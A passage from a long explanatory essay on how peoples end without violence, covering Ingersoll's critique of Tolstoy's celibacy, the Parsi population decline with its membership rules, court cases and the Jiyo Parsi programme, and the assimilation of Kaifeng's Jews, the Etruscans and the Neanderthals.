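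Ingersoll sees that, on Tolstoy's view, only vice keeps the human race going and the highest virtue would end it. He takes this as a sign that Tolstoy has mistaken celibacy for virtue. He thinks civilisation and happiness depend on desire between men and women, and that children repay their father's care a thousand times over. He grants that Tolstoy follows Christ and Paul faithfully, and he blames them as well. Christians of this kind, he says, treat life as a dock where they wait for a ship to eternity, so they have no reason to care what happens there. He holds that woman's love alone justifies the existence and continuation of the race.

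Ingersoll says plainly what the world would lose, which Augustine and the Shakers hardly mention. His example is weaker, because he praises women for joyfully risking death in childbirth, and some women might have preferred not to take that risk. His attack is also aimed at Tolstoy's contempt for sexual love, so it would hardly apply to someone who thought well of marriage and chose to live without it.

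### What the objection proves

In the same essay, Ingersoll applies this kind of argument to another of Christ's commands. He asks who would buy if everyone sold their goods and gave the money to the poor. His question shows that not everyone could obey the command at once, but not that a person who sells his goods does anything wrong. Surgery is likewise a respectable profession, even though people would starve if everyone became a surgeon.

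The force of the objection depends on how one describes the practice. If everyone followed the rule "Have no children", humanity would end. Everyone could follow the rule "Have no children if you feel called to celibacy, as long as enough other people have them" without that result, and White and Taylor's two orders fit this second description. The objection therefore has force against Green and Wells, who at their strictest make celibacy a condition of salvation for everyone who has heard the gospel, but very little against a person who chooses celibacy without demanding it of others.

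The best-known version of the test comes from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who asked whether a person could want everyone to act on the same principle. False promises fail because if everyone made them, nobody would believe promises and the lie would not work. Personal celibacy does not defeat itself, since everyone could stay celibate until the last of them died. A celibate society that hopes to last has more trouble with the test, because it needs new members from outside. If everyone had followed the Shakers' example, they would have had no one left to recruit.

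A population can remain steady even if half its women are celibate. If a share *c* of women have no children, the others must have 2.1 ÷ (1 − *c*) on average to keep the population steady. That is 2.3 if one woman in ten is celibate and 4.2 if half are, and many societies have had families of that size. However, as celibacy spreads, the remaining parents must have more children, and each additional celibate raises that number by more.

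### The replies without an afterlife

Augustine's reply depends entirely on there being a City of God for universal celibacy to fill. For someone who does not believe in that city, universal celibacy would only empty the earth. His demand for a pure motive still makes sense, but a good motive would not make up for the loss of the human race.

Green and Wells would have to give up the heavenly principle and the purifying fire, but their comparison with war would still hold. A childless generation that dies of old age has suffered nothing like a massacre, and people who tolerate massacres are in a poor position to complain about celibates. But this shows only that ending by abstinence is better than ending by slaughter. The charge of hypocrisy is also limited, because a pacifist with no interest in sex could raise the same objection and would deserve an answer.

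White and Taylor predicted that most people would go on marrying. That prediction does not depend on God, and it has held up well. But because it assumes that most people will keep marrying, it cannot excuse an ending in which nobody has children.

Tolstoy's letter to Chertkov is harder to classify. He dismisses the human animal without mentioning heaven, but he requires that love continue, so there must still be beings who love. He never explains who these beings would be or where they would come from once people stopped having children. If nobody came after, the end of humanity would be a catastrophe by his own standard. A successionist might propose AI systems as these beings, but would first have to show that they can love.

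An atheist could accept Tolstoy's argument about hungry children, because it doesn't depend on an afterlife or a divine plan. The argument applies only while there are children in need, so it doesn't support extinction. Once they were all fed and housed, a Christian could, by Tolstoy's reasoning, marry with a clear conscience.

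## The Parsis: low fertility, marriage rules and a state programme for births

The Parsis are Zoroastrians, followers of the ancient Iranian prophet Zarathustra. Their ancestors settled in western India more than a thousand years ago. Parsis take no vow of celibacy, and their own councils pay couples to have more children. Yet the Indian census counted 114,890 Parsis in 1941 and 57,264 in 2011.

According to tradition, the first Parsi migrants were fleeing religious persecution, though some historians think trade mattered as much. Shroff and Castro (2011), in *The potential impact of intermarriage on the population decline of the Parsis*, describe how the Parsis became merchants in the ports of Gujarat, then go-betweens for the European trading companies, and by the mid-nineteenth century an elite in British Bombay, now Mumbai. In 1905–06 they made up a quarter of the Indians in the city's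 top two income brackets. Poverty and persecution cannot explain their decline, because it began when they were among the richest and best-educated people in India.

### Counting the decline

The census count fell to 111,791 in 1951 because the partition of India left about 5,000 Parsis in Pakistan. The real decline began in the following decade, with deaths exceeding births every year from 1955 onwards. The count fell to 100,772 in 1961 and 71,630 in 1981. It rose to 76,382 in 1991, but births cannot account for the increase, so the 1981 census probably missed several thousand people. By 2001 the count was 69,601.

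The latest census count is from 2011. In May 2026 the minister for minority affairs, Kiren Rijiju, put the number at 52,000 to 55,000, ThePrint reported. That estimate looks high. In Mumbai alone, Parsi deaths exceeded births by 723 in 2010 and by 582 in 2013. If the city had lost 600 Parsis a year this way since 2011, the national total would have fallen to about 48,000, even without emigration.

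The most widely quoted warning comes from Dinshaw Tamboly, chair of the WZO Trust Funds, a Zoroastrian charity. He told a government seminar in Mumbai on 9 May 2026 that India could have fewer than 10,000 Parsis by 2101 if the present trend continued, the Free Press Journal reported. According to a report of the event, *NCM Champions Landmark Seminar On Parsi Community’s Survival And Growth* (2026), he assumed a fall of 18% per decade. At that rate, 57,264 people would fall to about 9,600 over nine decades.

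The result depends heavily on the assumed fall of 18% per decade, which is roughly what happened between 2001 and 2011. The average from 1941 to 2011 was about 9.5% per decade. An older calculation by Tamboly, in Delhi Parsis' *Decline of the Parsi Community*, used a fall of 10% per decade from the 2001 census and gave 24,268 Parsis in 2100. But the higher rate is reasonable, because a fertility rate of 0.9 would reduce the population by about 25% per decade once the older, larger generations have died.

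### Why there are so few births

The total fertility rate of Bombay's Parsis was 4.41 children per woman in 1881. It fell to 2.93 by the 1920s, dropped below replacement level in the 1960s and reached 0.94 in 1999. Shroff and Castro link the start of this decline to girls' schooling. In 1860, Parsis were less than a tenth of Bombay's population, but 485 of the 635 girls enrolled in its schools and colleges were Parsi. Educated women married later and often worked outside the home. In 1890 most Parsi women married between 16 and 20, but by the 1940s they usually married between 25 and 29.

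Research published by Axelrod in 1990, and summarised by Shroff and Castro, found that Parsi couples who were cousins had more children on average than other Parsi couples, after allowing for how long they had been married. This contradicts the claim that marriages between cousins, which used to be common among Parsis, lowered the birth rate by causing infertility. Parsi wives also took no longer to have a first child than wives in other wealthy Indian communities. Some couples struggle with infertility, especially if they marry late, but there is no sign of an inherited defect in the whole community.

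Many Parsis never marry. The share of women who reached the end of their childbearing years unmarried rose from under 1% in 1881 to 17% in 1971. Estimates for 1999 conflict. Shroff and Castro cite a survey in which 30% of women stayed single for life. *Demographic and Socio-economic Challenges of Parsis in Contemporary India*, a set of slides by Bharat (2026), the former head of the Tata Institute of Social Sciences, gives 10 to 15% for women aged 40 to 70 in Greater Bombay. Even the higher figure leaves most of the shortfall in births unexplained. If 30% of women have no children and the overall fertility rate is 0.9 children per woman, the other 70% have about 1.3 each. If every woman married and had 1.3 children, the community would still be shrinking fast.

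Parsis often cite money and housing as reasons for being single. In a 1991 study, 400 of 1,000 unmarried men and 150 of 1,000 unmarried women gave low income as a reason. Most were not poor by Indian standards, but they compared themselves with the position Parsis used to hold in Bombay. Nearly 90% of Parsis also thought a couple should have its own home, which few young people in the city can afford. Of the single people over 35 in Bharat's data, 43% had failed to find a suitable Parsi partner.

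Emigration to Britain, North America and Australia has further reduced India's Parsi population. Nobody records how many leave each year, but if most are young adults, the population also loses the children they would have had in India.

The Parsis are shrinking mostly because educated people chose careers, later marriages and small families. Nobody wronged the community by making those choices. Still, 28% of respondents in Bharat's figures had fewer children than they wanted, citing costs, cramped homes and the lack of reliable childcare.

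### Who counts as a Parsi

Zoroastrians in India do not traditionally accept converts, so a Parsi must have Parsi parentage. The legal definition goes back to a Bombay High Court judgment of 1908. The children of a Parsi man and an outsider count as Parsis, but those of a Parsi woman and an outsider do not. A Parsi man's wife does not become a Parsi by marrying him. A Parsi woman who marries an outsider remains a Parsi in law, but many orthodox Parsis no longer treat her as one. The definition depends little on belief, and one of the judges in 1908 remarked that a Parsi who converted to another religion would still be a Parsi.

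A child who does not count as Parsi usually cannot have a *navjote*, the ceremony of initiation into the faith, or enter a fire temple, where priests tend a sacred flame. Women who marry out may also be barred from fire temples and family funerals. In Bharat's data, 90% of these women still practised the religion, but only 15% had held a navjote for their children. The rule affects more families every year, as mixed marriages rose from 19% of Parsi marriages in Mumbai in 1991 to 47.5% in 2022.

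Defenders of the rule see the Parsis as a people as well as a congregation. A trustee of the Bombay Parsi Punchayet, the community's main charitable trust in the city, said in ThePrint's *Parsis are choosing between extinction and purity* that anyone may embrace the Zoroastrian faith but not everyone can become a Parsi. He called the Parsis "a small tribe" that is happy with its numbers. Defenders also worry about property. The Punchayet controls about 4,200 homes, some rented for as little as 36 rupees, and a trustee feared that people would join to get cheap housing. The judges in 1908 had the same worry about the community's rich endowments.

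These arguments support a closed community better than they support a rule that treats daughters and sons differently. A child with one Parsi parent has the same share of Parsi ancestry whether that parent is the mother or the father. A Parsi woman's son is also not an outsider attracted by low rents. If there is too little housing for the children of mixed marriages, the trust could ration it regardless of which parent is Parsi.

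Opponents also dispute that the rule is Zoroastrian. Vispy Wadia, who leads an association of intermarried Parsis, thinks the community copied it from the Hindu caste system after arriving in India. Avesta Irani, a priest from Iran, told ThePrint he was shocked to find Zoroastrians keeping people out of fire temples, which he says happens nowhere else. *Can the great decline of the Parsis be stemmed?*, an August 2026 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, argues that if the rule is meant to pass on faith and culture, it should favour mothers, since they still do more of the upbringing.

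The rule may still have wide support. In a survey of 761 Parsis published in 2017, only 4.4% thought a Parsi woman's children who had undergone a navjote should be considered members. Yet 70% of the unmarried young people in Bharat's data rejected the idea that mixed marriages make Parsi blood impure. A person can reject the theory of purity and still think a community should keep its inherited membership rules.

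### Goolrokh Gupta's case

Goolrokh Gupta was born a Parsi and married a Hindu under the Special Marriage Act, a 1954 law that lets people of different religions marry without converting. The Parsi trust in Valsad, Gujarat, bars women who marry this way from its fire temple and from funeral prayers. She sued and lost in the Gujarat High Court, which held that a woman's religious identity depends on her father before marriage and on her husband afterwards, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Parsi Excommunication*.

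Gupta took the case to India's Supreme Court in 2012. In December 2017 the trust told the judges that she and her sisters could attend the prayers and last rites when their parents died, according to The Wire's *Parsi Women Married Outside Community Can Perform Parents’ Last Rites*. The court praised the concession but did not decide whether the ban was lawful. It later attached her appeal to a larger dispute about Sabarimala, a Hindu temple in Kerala that used to exclude women of menstruating age. Nine judges took up general questions about how far a religious body's freedom to run its own affairs must give way to individual freedom of conscience and to equality.

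Gupta's counsel, Darius Khambata, told the court in May 2026 that no religion can strip a believing woman of her faith because of whom she married. According to LiveLaw (2026), he produced letters and resolutions from across India to show that Parsi bodies elsewhere admit such women, and pointed out that men may marry out freely. Justice B. V. Nagarathna seemed to agree. *How Can Right To Conscience Be Taken Away By Marriage?* (Bakshi, 2026) reports her saying that the exclusion looked like excommunication based purely on gender. She made this remark during argument, though some headlines presented it as a ruling.

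The nine judges finished hearing the case on 14 May. On 25 November, Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case by December* reported that Justice Nagarathna had hinted judgment might come before the court's Christmas break on 18 December. The judges are answering general questions, so Gupta's own appeal may still need a separate decision.

Even a complete victory for her would settle only whether a woman who marries out can worship as a Parsi. Another petition, brought by a boy through his Parsi mother, concerns the status of such a woman's children and directly challenges the 1908 judgment. Sakshi reported that his lawyers, who are Parsis themselves, called that judgment "blatantly discriminatory to women" and "downright racist". In a third case, Dina Budhraja is challenging the Parsi council in Nagpur. ThePrint's *Parsi woman married to Hindu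 couldn’t hold grandma’s last rites* reports that she had to hold her grandmother's funeral ceremony at her mother's house in 2024 because she was not allowed to pray in the temple.

### What admitting the excluded children would change

Liberal Parsis often argue that accepting the children of women who marry non-Parsis would slow the decline, while conservatives blame mixed marriages for it. Shroff and Castro tested both claims by projecting the Parsi population of Mumbai from 2001 to 2051.

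The model starts from the city's 46,557 Parsis in the 2001 census, nearly a quarter of them over 65 and fewer than 13% under 15. Death rates came from the records of the Towers of Silence and a crematorium, which together receive almost all the city's Parsi dead. These gave a life expectancy of 77.7 years for women and 73.5 for men. City birth records and the census gave a total fertility rate of 0.89, and marriage records showed that 32% of marriages were mixed. The model moves forward in five-year steps. At each step, some people in every age group die, the rest move up a group, and women of childbearing age have children at the set rate. The membership rule determines which of those children count as Parsi. The model leaves out migration.

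Shroff and Castro ran the model under the existing rule, under a rule that admits all children of mixed marriages, and under one that admits none. They repeated each run with fertility doubled, with fertility tripled, and with twice as many mixed marriages.

| Projected Parsis in Mumbai, 2051 | Existing rule | All children admitted | No mixed children admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility stays at 0.89 | 20,122 | 20,535 | 19,136 |
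| Fertility doubles to 1.78 | 31,756 | 32,911 | 29,036 |
| Fertility trebles to 2.67 | 47,116 | 49,344 | 41,913 |
| Mixed marriages double, fertility stays at 0.89 | 20,215 | 21,052 | 18,277 |

At current fertility, admitting the children of Parsi women who marry outsiders would add only 413 people by 2051, by which time the community would have lost more than 26,000. The gain is small because couples have so few children. The projections don't support the conservatives' claim either. Doubling the share of mixed marriages under the existing rule would leave the population slightly larger, because the children of Parsi men and outside women would more than make up for those lost through Parsi women.

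The community would stay at about its 2001 size only if its fertility tripled. A rate of 1.78 children per woman would be fairly high in much of Europe, but it would still leave Mumbai with about a third fewer Parsis than in 2001, partly because so many of those alive then were already too old to have children.

The model probably understates the effect of changing the rule. It holds marriage and birth rates fixed when the rule changes, yet Bharat reports that the threat of exclusion keeps some women single. If these women felt free to marry out, some would have children whom none of the projections include. The model also leaves out adults who have Parsi mothers but were not counted in the 2001 census, and who might join if they could. But these effects would have to be many times larger than the 413 in the table to stop the decline.

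The main result therefore stands, and neither reformers nor traditionalists can claim that their preferred rule would keep the community from dying out. The case for change has to rest on how the present rule treats women like Gupta and their children, who have a complaint even if a fairer rule would leave the number of Parsis in 2051 much the same.

### Jiyo Parsi

India's government started the Jiyo Parsi ("Live, Parsi") programme in 2013–14 to try to raise the Parsi birth rate. For most of the first decade it ran the programme with the Parzor Foundation, a heritage charity founded by Shernaz Cama, a professor of English. The programme pays for fertility tests and treatment, up to 800,000 rupees per couple for each child born, according to Parsi Times. Counsellors travelled to couples who asked for help. Kainaz Kerawala, a nurse in Gujarat, told ThePrint that through the programme she had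 a cyst removed and then conceived on her first attempt at IVF.

Since 2017–18, the programme has also paid parents an allowance for children and elderly relatives because, according to Cama, a young Parsi couple has eight dependants on average. Under the terms on the government's myScheme site, support for a child now lasts until age 18, and a couple with a child can receive 10,000 rupees a month for each dependent relative over 60. Only couples with a family income below 1.5 million rupees a year qualify for these allowances.

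The advertising attracted the most attention. One advertisement warned childless readers that their servants would inherit the family home. Critics called the campaign sexist and classist. Cama replied that it was meant to shock people and had started a debate, which was "much better than dying a natural death".

In August 2026 Rijiju told parliament that there had been 534 births since 2014–15, at a cost of 374 million rupees, according to IANS's *534 births since 2014-15 reflect success of Jiyo Parsi scheme*. That is about 45 births a year, at roughly 700,000 rupees each. The pace has varied little for much of the programme's life, with 214 births in the first five years and 232 in the five years to 2024–25. It may have slowed recently. If Cama is right about the date, the official total had reached 403 by October 2022, which leaves 131 births for the almost four years since.

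The government also ended Parzor's contract in October 2022 and began paying families directly. The counselling cell in Mumbai closed. Kerawala wanted advice about having a second child and no longer knew whom to ask. Other families have complained of late payments. The government planned to spend 100 million rupees a year, according to IMPRI, an Indian policy institute, but spent about 35 million in 2025–26. Only 2.4 million of that went on medical help, less than went on publicity.

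*Jiyo Parsi Scheme* (IAS Exam Portal, 2025) reports that the official evaluation, by the International Institute for Population Sciences in 2025, found the programme largely successful in reaching its intended population. That finding does not show that the programme raised the birth rate. Some couples who received an allowance would have had a child anyway, so the 534 births are an upper limit on what the programme added. Even if it caused all of them, they would not make up for 2010 alone, when Parsi deaths in Mumbai exceeded births by 723. Sweden's generous family benefits helped raise its fertility rate by about a quarter in the 1980s, but the rate later fell back. A similar rise would take the Parsi fertility rate from 0.89 to about 1.1.

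### Objections to the programme

Some young women resent the attention to their private lives. "I am not a reproduction machine," Avaan Navdar, then 22, told ThePrint. She had sat through a talk at a holiday camp for teenagers about marrying within the community, and neighbours phoned her parents to complain about her non-Parsi boyfriend. Much of this pressure comes from other Parsis, not from the state, and nobody has to accept fertility treatment. The programme made it possible for a woman like Kerawala to have a child she wanted. The objection is much stronger against the advertisements, which targeted people who had not asked for help and shamed them for being single or childless.

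It is also fair to ask why taxpayers should pay for one community's births, particularly when the state discourages large families elsewhere. Pearl Mistry, a former Jiyo Parsi counsellor, told the May 2026 seminar that a Parsi with three children can still be refused promotion in government organisations. Supporters usually reply that India would otherwise lose a religious tradition found in few other places, and that the sums are small for a national government. This reasonably justifies helping people who want children and cannot afford them. It is less convincing when the official terms offer the allowances to "Parsi couples", which appears to exclude a Parsi woman with a Hindu husband. If so, the state would be paying to preserve the community while adopting the boundary she is challenging in court.

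The magazine Parsiana attacked the community's priorities in a 2019 editorial. It argued that a large community might be able to turn people away without harming itself, but that the Parsis have fire temples without worshippers and empty hospital beds. It recommended following the old Parsi schools, which admitted non-Parsi children instead of closing.

### Whether survival is worth a change of rules

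Some Parsis have stopped expecting the community to survive in India. Yezad Kapadia, who headed the Parsi association in Delhi, told the South China Morning Post that its disappearance within fifty years was "a fait accompli". The Hindustan Times piece similarly concludes that extinction is probably certain, "whether via closed doors or open". If nothing will save the community, a traditionalist may see no reason to give up its customs in its last decades, while a reformer may see no reason to keep enforcing customs that hurt people.

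Speakers at the May seminar agreed on a "balanced approach" that would keep Zoroastrian identity pure while adapting to modern life, but they did not settle whether that includes the children of Parsi women who marry out. Hoshaang Gotlaa, who runs a children's club in Mumbai, admits these children despite complaints. Wadia says it is an open secret that women who married out, and their children, already enter fire temples that officially exclude them. According to Ramakrishnan's *Mumbai Parsis Voice Concern Over Priests Joining Webinars*, traditionalists objected in 2026 when senior priests were due to join online talks by a London group with liberal views on marriage.

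Much of the quarrel is about what ought to survive. Wadia wants the religion to continue and thinks the community is sacrificing it for a supposed purity. The trustee who spoke of a small tribe wants a particular people to continue, and converts would not help with that.

In 2017 Wadia's side opened a fire temple in Pune that admits worshippers of every faith. Women who married outside the community travel there from Gujarat, Kolkata and Bengaluru to have their children initiated, and ThePrint describes them crying as they pray beside their children in a temple for the first time. Under the trustee's definition, initiation makes these children Zoroastrian but not Parsi.

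## Peoples absorbed by their neighbours: the Jews of Kaifeng, the Etruscans and the Neanderthals

The Parsis have kept strict rules about who belongs while their numbers have fallen. By contrast, a people that ends through assimilation can have many living descendants, none of whom speaks its language or follows its customs.

The Jews of Kaifeng in central China assimilated into the surrounding population, with little sign that they were forced to. Rome conquered the Etruscans of central Italy before it absorbed them. Interbreeding with modern humans may have helped to end the Neanderthals, but researchers disagree about how much.

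### The Jews of Kaifeng

Jews from Persia came to China along the Silk Roads and settled in Kaifeng, then the imperial capital, during the Song dynasty (960–1279). They built a synagogue in 1163. Estimates of the community's size at its height range from 2,500 to 5,000. In *From Revival to Erasure*, the journalist Jordyn Haime (2026) describes how its members organised themselves into clans, worshipped their ancestors and passed on Jewish identity through fathers, although Jewish law traditionally traces it through mothers. Their neighbours saw them as one local sect among many. One name for them was "the sect that pulls out the sinews", after a rule of kosher butchery.

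The historian Irene Eber, whose work Haime draws on, thought these Chinese habits helped Judaism last so long in Kaifeng because they kept the religion from looking foreign. But fitting in also opened careers in government, which drew the ablest men away from religious leadership. Zhao Yingcheng, born in 1619, knew both Hebrew and Chinese. He passed the highest imperial examination in 1646 and then served as an official in provinces far from Kaifeng.

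The community also lost touch with other Jews. *The Jewish Colony at Kaifeng* describes inscriptions recording that Jews elsewhere in China, probably in the port of Ningbo, supplied new copies of the scriptures between 1457 and 1465. Once these contacts ended, the congregation could not turn to other Jews to replace any books or teachers it lost.

Floods destroyed the synagogue in 1461 and 1642, and a fire did in 1600, but the community rebuilt it each time. According to My Jewish Learning's *The Jews of Kaifeng*, another flood destroyed the last building in the 1860s. The missionary W. A. P. Martin found no synagogue when he visited in 1866. *1851 August 2nd*, a page on the community's history, describes a group impoverished by decades of rebellion in central China. Many had moved away, and those who stayed sold fruit and cakes or changed money. Some brought a parchment scroll of their Law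 to Martin's inn.

One visitor told Martin that he was the last rabbi's son and that his father had died in Gansu province thirty or forty years before, which would mean between 1826 and 1836. The historian Michael Pollak thinks the visitor was the rabbi's grandson, so *The Death of the Last Kaifeng Rabbi* (2025) dates the death to about 1810. My Jewish Learning puts it in the 1860s, which doesn't fit Martin's report. Martin wrote that the community's last knowledge of Hebrew had died with the rabbi, so for at least thirty years its members had probably owned scriptures they could not read.

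The rabbi's death did more lasting damage than the floods, because a congregation can rebuild a synagogue with money and labour but needs someone who knows Hebrew to train the next rabbi. The Jerusalem Post's *The Lost Jews of Kaifeng* also attributes the community's end to assimilation rather than the flood of 1642.

The historian Zhou Xun doubts much of this story and has called it "a pure Western invention". She notes that missionaries, who had reasons to want to find Jews in China, described them as both well read in Hebrew and ignorant of their religion. Outright invention is unlikely, because the community called itself Israelite on a stone inscription of 1489, more than a century before the Jesuits described it. But her criticism makes it hard to know how observant Kaifeng's Jews were, and so how much later generations gave up.

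Accounts also differ on how voluntary the assimilation was. Aish's *Kaifeng's Jews* states that the community never suffered persecution or discrimination in 800 years, whereas MercatorNet, an opinion magazine, blames forced intermarriage. Haime describes the early adoption of Chinese ways as voluntary and says coercion came later, giving examples from the 1950s onwards. By then the community had been without a rabbi for more than a century. There is little evidence that anyone forced its members to stop being Jews, though poverty and floods limited which Jewish practices they could keep up.

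Fewer than 1,000 people of Jewish descent still live in Kaifeng, and far fewer try to practise Judaism. Families remember their ancestry, which is associated with eight surnames, including Ai, Shi and Zhao. In 1953 the central government refused to recognise them as an ethnic minority because it thought they had assimilated too far. Some still had household registration papers that listed them as Jews. After a group showed these to the Israeli consulate and demanded citizenship, Chinese officials changed the entries to Han, China's majority ethnic group, or Hui, a largely Muslim minority.

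Foreign groups taught Hebrew and Jewish customs in Kaifeng until 2015, when the authorities expelled them and began removing signs and museum exhibits about the city's Jews. Foreign Jews can still worship in China at approved places, but descendants of the Kaifeng Jews may not join them. Israel does not accept these descendants as Jews unless they convert, which nineteen had done by 2016.

### The Etruscans

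The Etruscans flourished in what are now Tuscany, Umbria and northern Lazio from about 800 BC. Their language was unrelated to Latin. Rome conquered them in a series of wars that ended in 264 BC, but they kept their language and religion for centuries. The language died out under the Empire. No Etruscan history, poetry or philosophy survives, and much of what is known about the Etruscans comes from finds such as grave goods, according to *Mitogenomes from The 1000 Genome Project Reveal New Near Eastern Features*.

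Far more of their ancestry survives. In *The origin and legacy of the Etruscans*, Posth, Zaro and colleagues (2021) analysed DNA from the bones and teeth of 82 people who lived in central and southern Italy between 800 BC and AD 1000. Of the 48 who lived before AD 1, 40 belonged to a single genetic cluster, which stayed much the same through the Roman takeover. The other eight had ancestry from North Africa, central Europe or the Near East, but people like them left little trace in the local population.

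The big change came under the Empire. Posth and colleagues estimate that people in the region then got 38% to 59% of their ancestry from the Levant or Anatolia. After AD 500, northern Europeans, probably including the Lombards who conquered much of Italy, contributed 10% to 40%. If half of the earlier ancestry remained after the Empire, and four-fifths of the resulting mixture remained after the early Middle Ages, about 40% of the region's ancestry in AD 1000 went back to Etruscan times. The full range of estimates gives about 25% to 56%. Posth and colleagues found that the gene pool of today's central Italians was largely in place by AD 1000.

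Ghirotto, Tassi and colleagues noted in *Origins and Evolution of the Etruscans’ mtDNA* (2013) that every previous attempt to fit Etruscans and modern populations into one genealogy had failed. Those attempts relied on mitochondrial DNA, which reflects only a small part of people's ancestry because they inherit it only from their mothers.

The estimate for the Empire rests on only six people, but newer work supports it. *Ancient DNA challenges prevailing interpretations of the Pompeii plaster casts* (2024) found similar eastern Mediterranean ancestry in five victims of the AD 79 eruption at Pompeii, well south of Etruria. For the earlier period, *Bioarchaeology aids the cultural understanding of six characters* (2024) covers people buried at the Etruscan city of Tarquinia. One was genetically similar to populations around the Baltic and in Scandinavia, and the others clustered with the main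 group of Iron Age Italians.

This genetic stability is weaker evidence of a gentle takeover than it may seem. Etruscans and Latins were genetically almost identical, so a Latin family that seized an Etruscan farm would be hard to distinguish from an Etruscan family that stayed. Posth and colleagues accept that they could not detect mixing between such similar neighbours. They still think Rome absorbed Etruria politically without replacing its people, because this fits the historical record and the long survival of the Etruscan language.

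The Etruscans also show that ancestry and language can change independently. Before 800 BC, newcomers with ancestry from the Eurasian steppe contributed between a quarter and a half of the Etruscans' ancestry, depending on which earlier population is used to represent the newcomers. Such newcomers probably brought Indo-European languages to Europe, yet the people of Etruria kept or adopted a language from another family. Under Roman rule, Etruscan declined even though the gene pool had barely changed.

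### Does absorption after conquest count as peaceful?

The wars killed Etruscans, so their end as an independent people was not peaceful. The end of their language is harder to judge. The last families to speak it at home lived at least eight generations after the final war, and they may have switched to Latin for ordinary reasons such as work, marriage or a career in public life. Parents who made that choice did nothing wrong, but Latin offered those advantages in Etruria because Rome had won.

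The Etruscans are not the blameless example that the argument from precedent needs, because conquest was part of their absorption, even if the last stage was as free as the marriages of Kaifeng's Jews. One could reply that a conquest stops mattering after enough time, since most of the world's large languages owe some of their reach to old wars. Time may well remove any claim to compensation, but the process still harmed people.

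Much of the mixing under the Empire also had a violent background. Posth and colleagues think the movement of slaves, and possibly soldiers, helped bring in the new ancestry, alongside wider migration from the eastern Mediterranean. They also found that male lines changed more than female ones, so the newcomers probably included many men. We can't tell from the genetic mixture whether the parents were free spouses or a master and his slave.

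### Could interbreeding alone have ended the Neanderthals?

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago, and disappeared after modern humans spread into the same lands. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) argues that small numbers of modern humans arriving over time could have absorbed them without war, disease or any superiority.

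Dilution compounds over generations. If newcomers replace 1% of a gene pool in each generation, 99% of the original ancestry remains after one generation, 98.01% after two, and 0.99<sup>*g*</sup> after *g* generations. Half is left after 69 generations and about 2% after 400, which is roughly 2,100 and 12,000 years at thirty years per generation.

Amadei and colleagues model many small Neanderthal tribes, each of constant size. Occasionally, a few modern humans join a tribe and replace an equal number of its members. They come from a population so much larger that it never runs out of newcomers and remains genetically modern human. Neither group's genes give a survival advantage, and people choose partners without regard to origin. Arrivals are at least fifty years apart, so the new genes have time to spread through the tribe before more people come.

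If newcomers make up a share *r* of the breeding adults at each arrival, the Neanderthal share of the gene pool after *n* arrivals is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Everyone has two copies of most genes, so the chance that both copies of a given gene are modern human is [1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ]². Amadei and colleagues treat replacement as nearly complete when this chance reaches 99%, at which point about 0.5% of the gene copies are Neanderthal.

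For example, if a group with 40 breeding adults took in one newcomer each century, *r* would be 2.5% and replacement would take about 210 arrivals, or 21,000 years. Amadei and colleagues tried a range of intervals and found that replacement within 10,000 to 30,000 years needs newcomers to make up 0.8% to 8% of the breeding adults at each arrival.

These results depend on how long the two populations lived side by side. Some researchers think they overlapped in Europe for only 5,000 to 6,000 years. At 1% per generation, about 16% of Neanderthal ancestry would remain after 5,500 years. Amadei and colleagues assume a longer period because the populations also met outside Europe, and much earlier.

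The assumption of constant population size matters more for whether the ending was peaceful. The model removes one resident for each newcomer, and its equations are the same whether that resident moved away, died childless or was killed. So even if the model is right about the genes, it cannot show that the process was peaceful.

### The evidence against dilution

If dilution was widespread, some of the last Neanderthals should have had recent modern human ancestors. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of such ancestry in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*. DNA from another population arrives in long stretches that break up over the generations, so long stretches indicate recent mixing. Modern humans had reached Europe at most 500 generations before these Neanderthals lived, so any mixing since then should have left several stretches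 longer than one centimorgan, a unit of genetic distance. The longest candidate they found was 0.41 centimorgans.

Scientists now have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived within the last 50,000 years, and none shows recent modern human ancestry. By contrast, all 13 modern human genomes from Eurasia that are more than 40,000 years old contain Neanderthal DNA, and four of those people had a Neanderthal ancestor four to ten generations back.

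Amadei and colleagues anticipated this problem. They suggest that, by about 40,000 years ago, the groups scientists can still identify as Neanderthal were the isolated few that newcomers had not reached. That could be true, but it makes the model hard to test, because any unmixed Neanderthal then counts as an exception. With 16 exceptions and no late Neanderthal from partway through the process, dilution was probably not the main cause, at least in Europe. Amadei and colleagues also say that other causes probably played a part.

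Bossoms Mesa and colleagues offer another possibility, that the children of mixed couples grew up mainly among modern humans. Neanderthal groups would then have lost these children, much as the Parsis lose the children of women who marry out. This would still be a kind of absorption, but it would have shrunk Neanderthal groups without adding modern human genes to them.

Genetic patterns hint at who had children with whom. *Cultural and social drivers of human genetic variation*, a 2026 review, notes that Neanderthals had relatively more modern human DNA on the X chromosome than on the chromosomes that both sexes inherit equally. The excess was smallest where genes do important work, so natural selection does not explain it well. Mothers pass an X chromosome to every child and fathers only to their daughters, so the pattern would arise if modern human women had children with Neanderthal men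 more often than the other way round. It does not show whether the women joined those men willingly.

### Rival explanations

Competition with modern humans is the most commonly accepted explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance, according to *Living on the edge* (2019). Better tools, a broader diet or larger social networks would have helped modern humans take the food that Neanderthals needed, but some prehistorians doubt that modern humans were so superior. Other researchers blame swings in climate, a volcanic eruption or diseases that modern humans brought.

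Other explanations involve no enemy or disaster. Small, scattered populations can die out through bad luck with births and deaths, or because their members cannot find mates. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, showed that modern humans could have replaced the Neanderthals by chance through repeated migration from Africa, even if neither population had any advantage. Their model requires no interbreeding, because modern humans fill the space left when Neanderthal groups die out.

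New DNA evidence supports part of the demographic case. Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, compared 59 mitochondrial genomes and found that most late Neanderthals in Europe belonged to a single maternal line, which began to branch about 65,000 years ago in south-western France. They infer that the population had little diversity because it shrank into a small area and then spread out again. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues, however, found no build-up of harmful mutations over time and no recent inbreeding in the best-preserved genome from Goyet cave in Belgium. The Neanderthals may have been few and vulnerable to chance events, but slow genetic decay probably did not cause their extinction.

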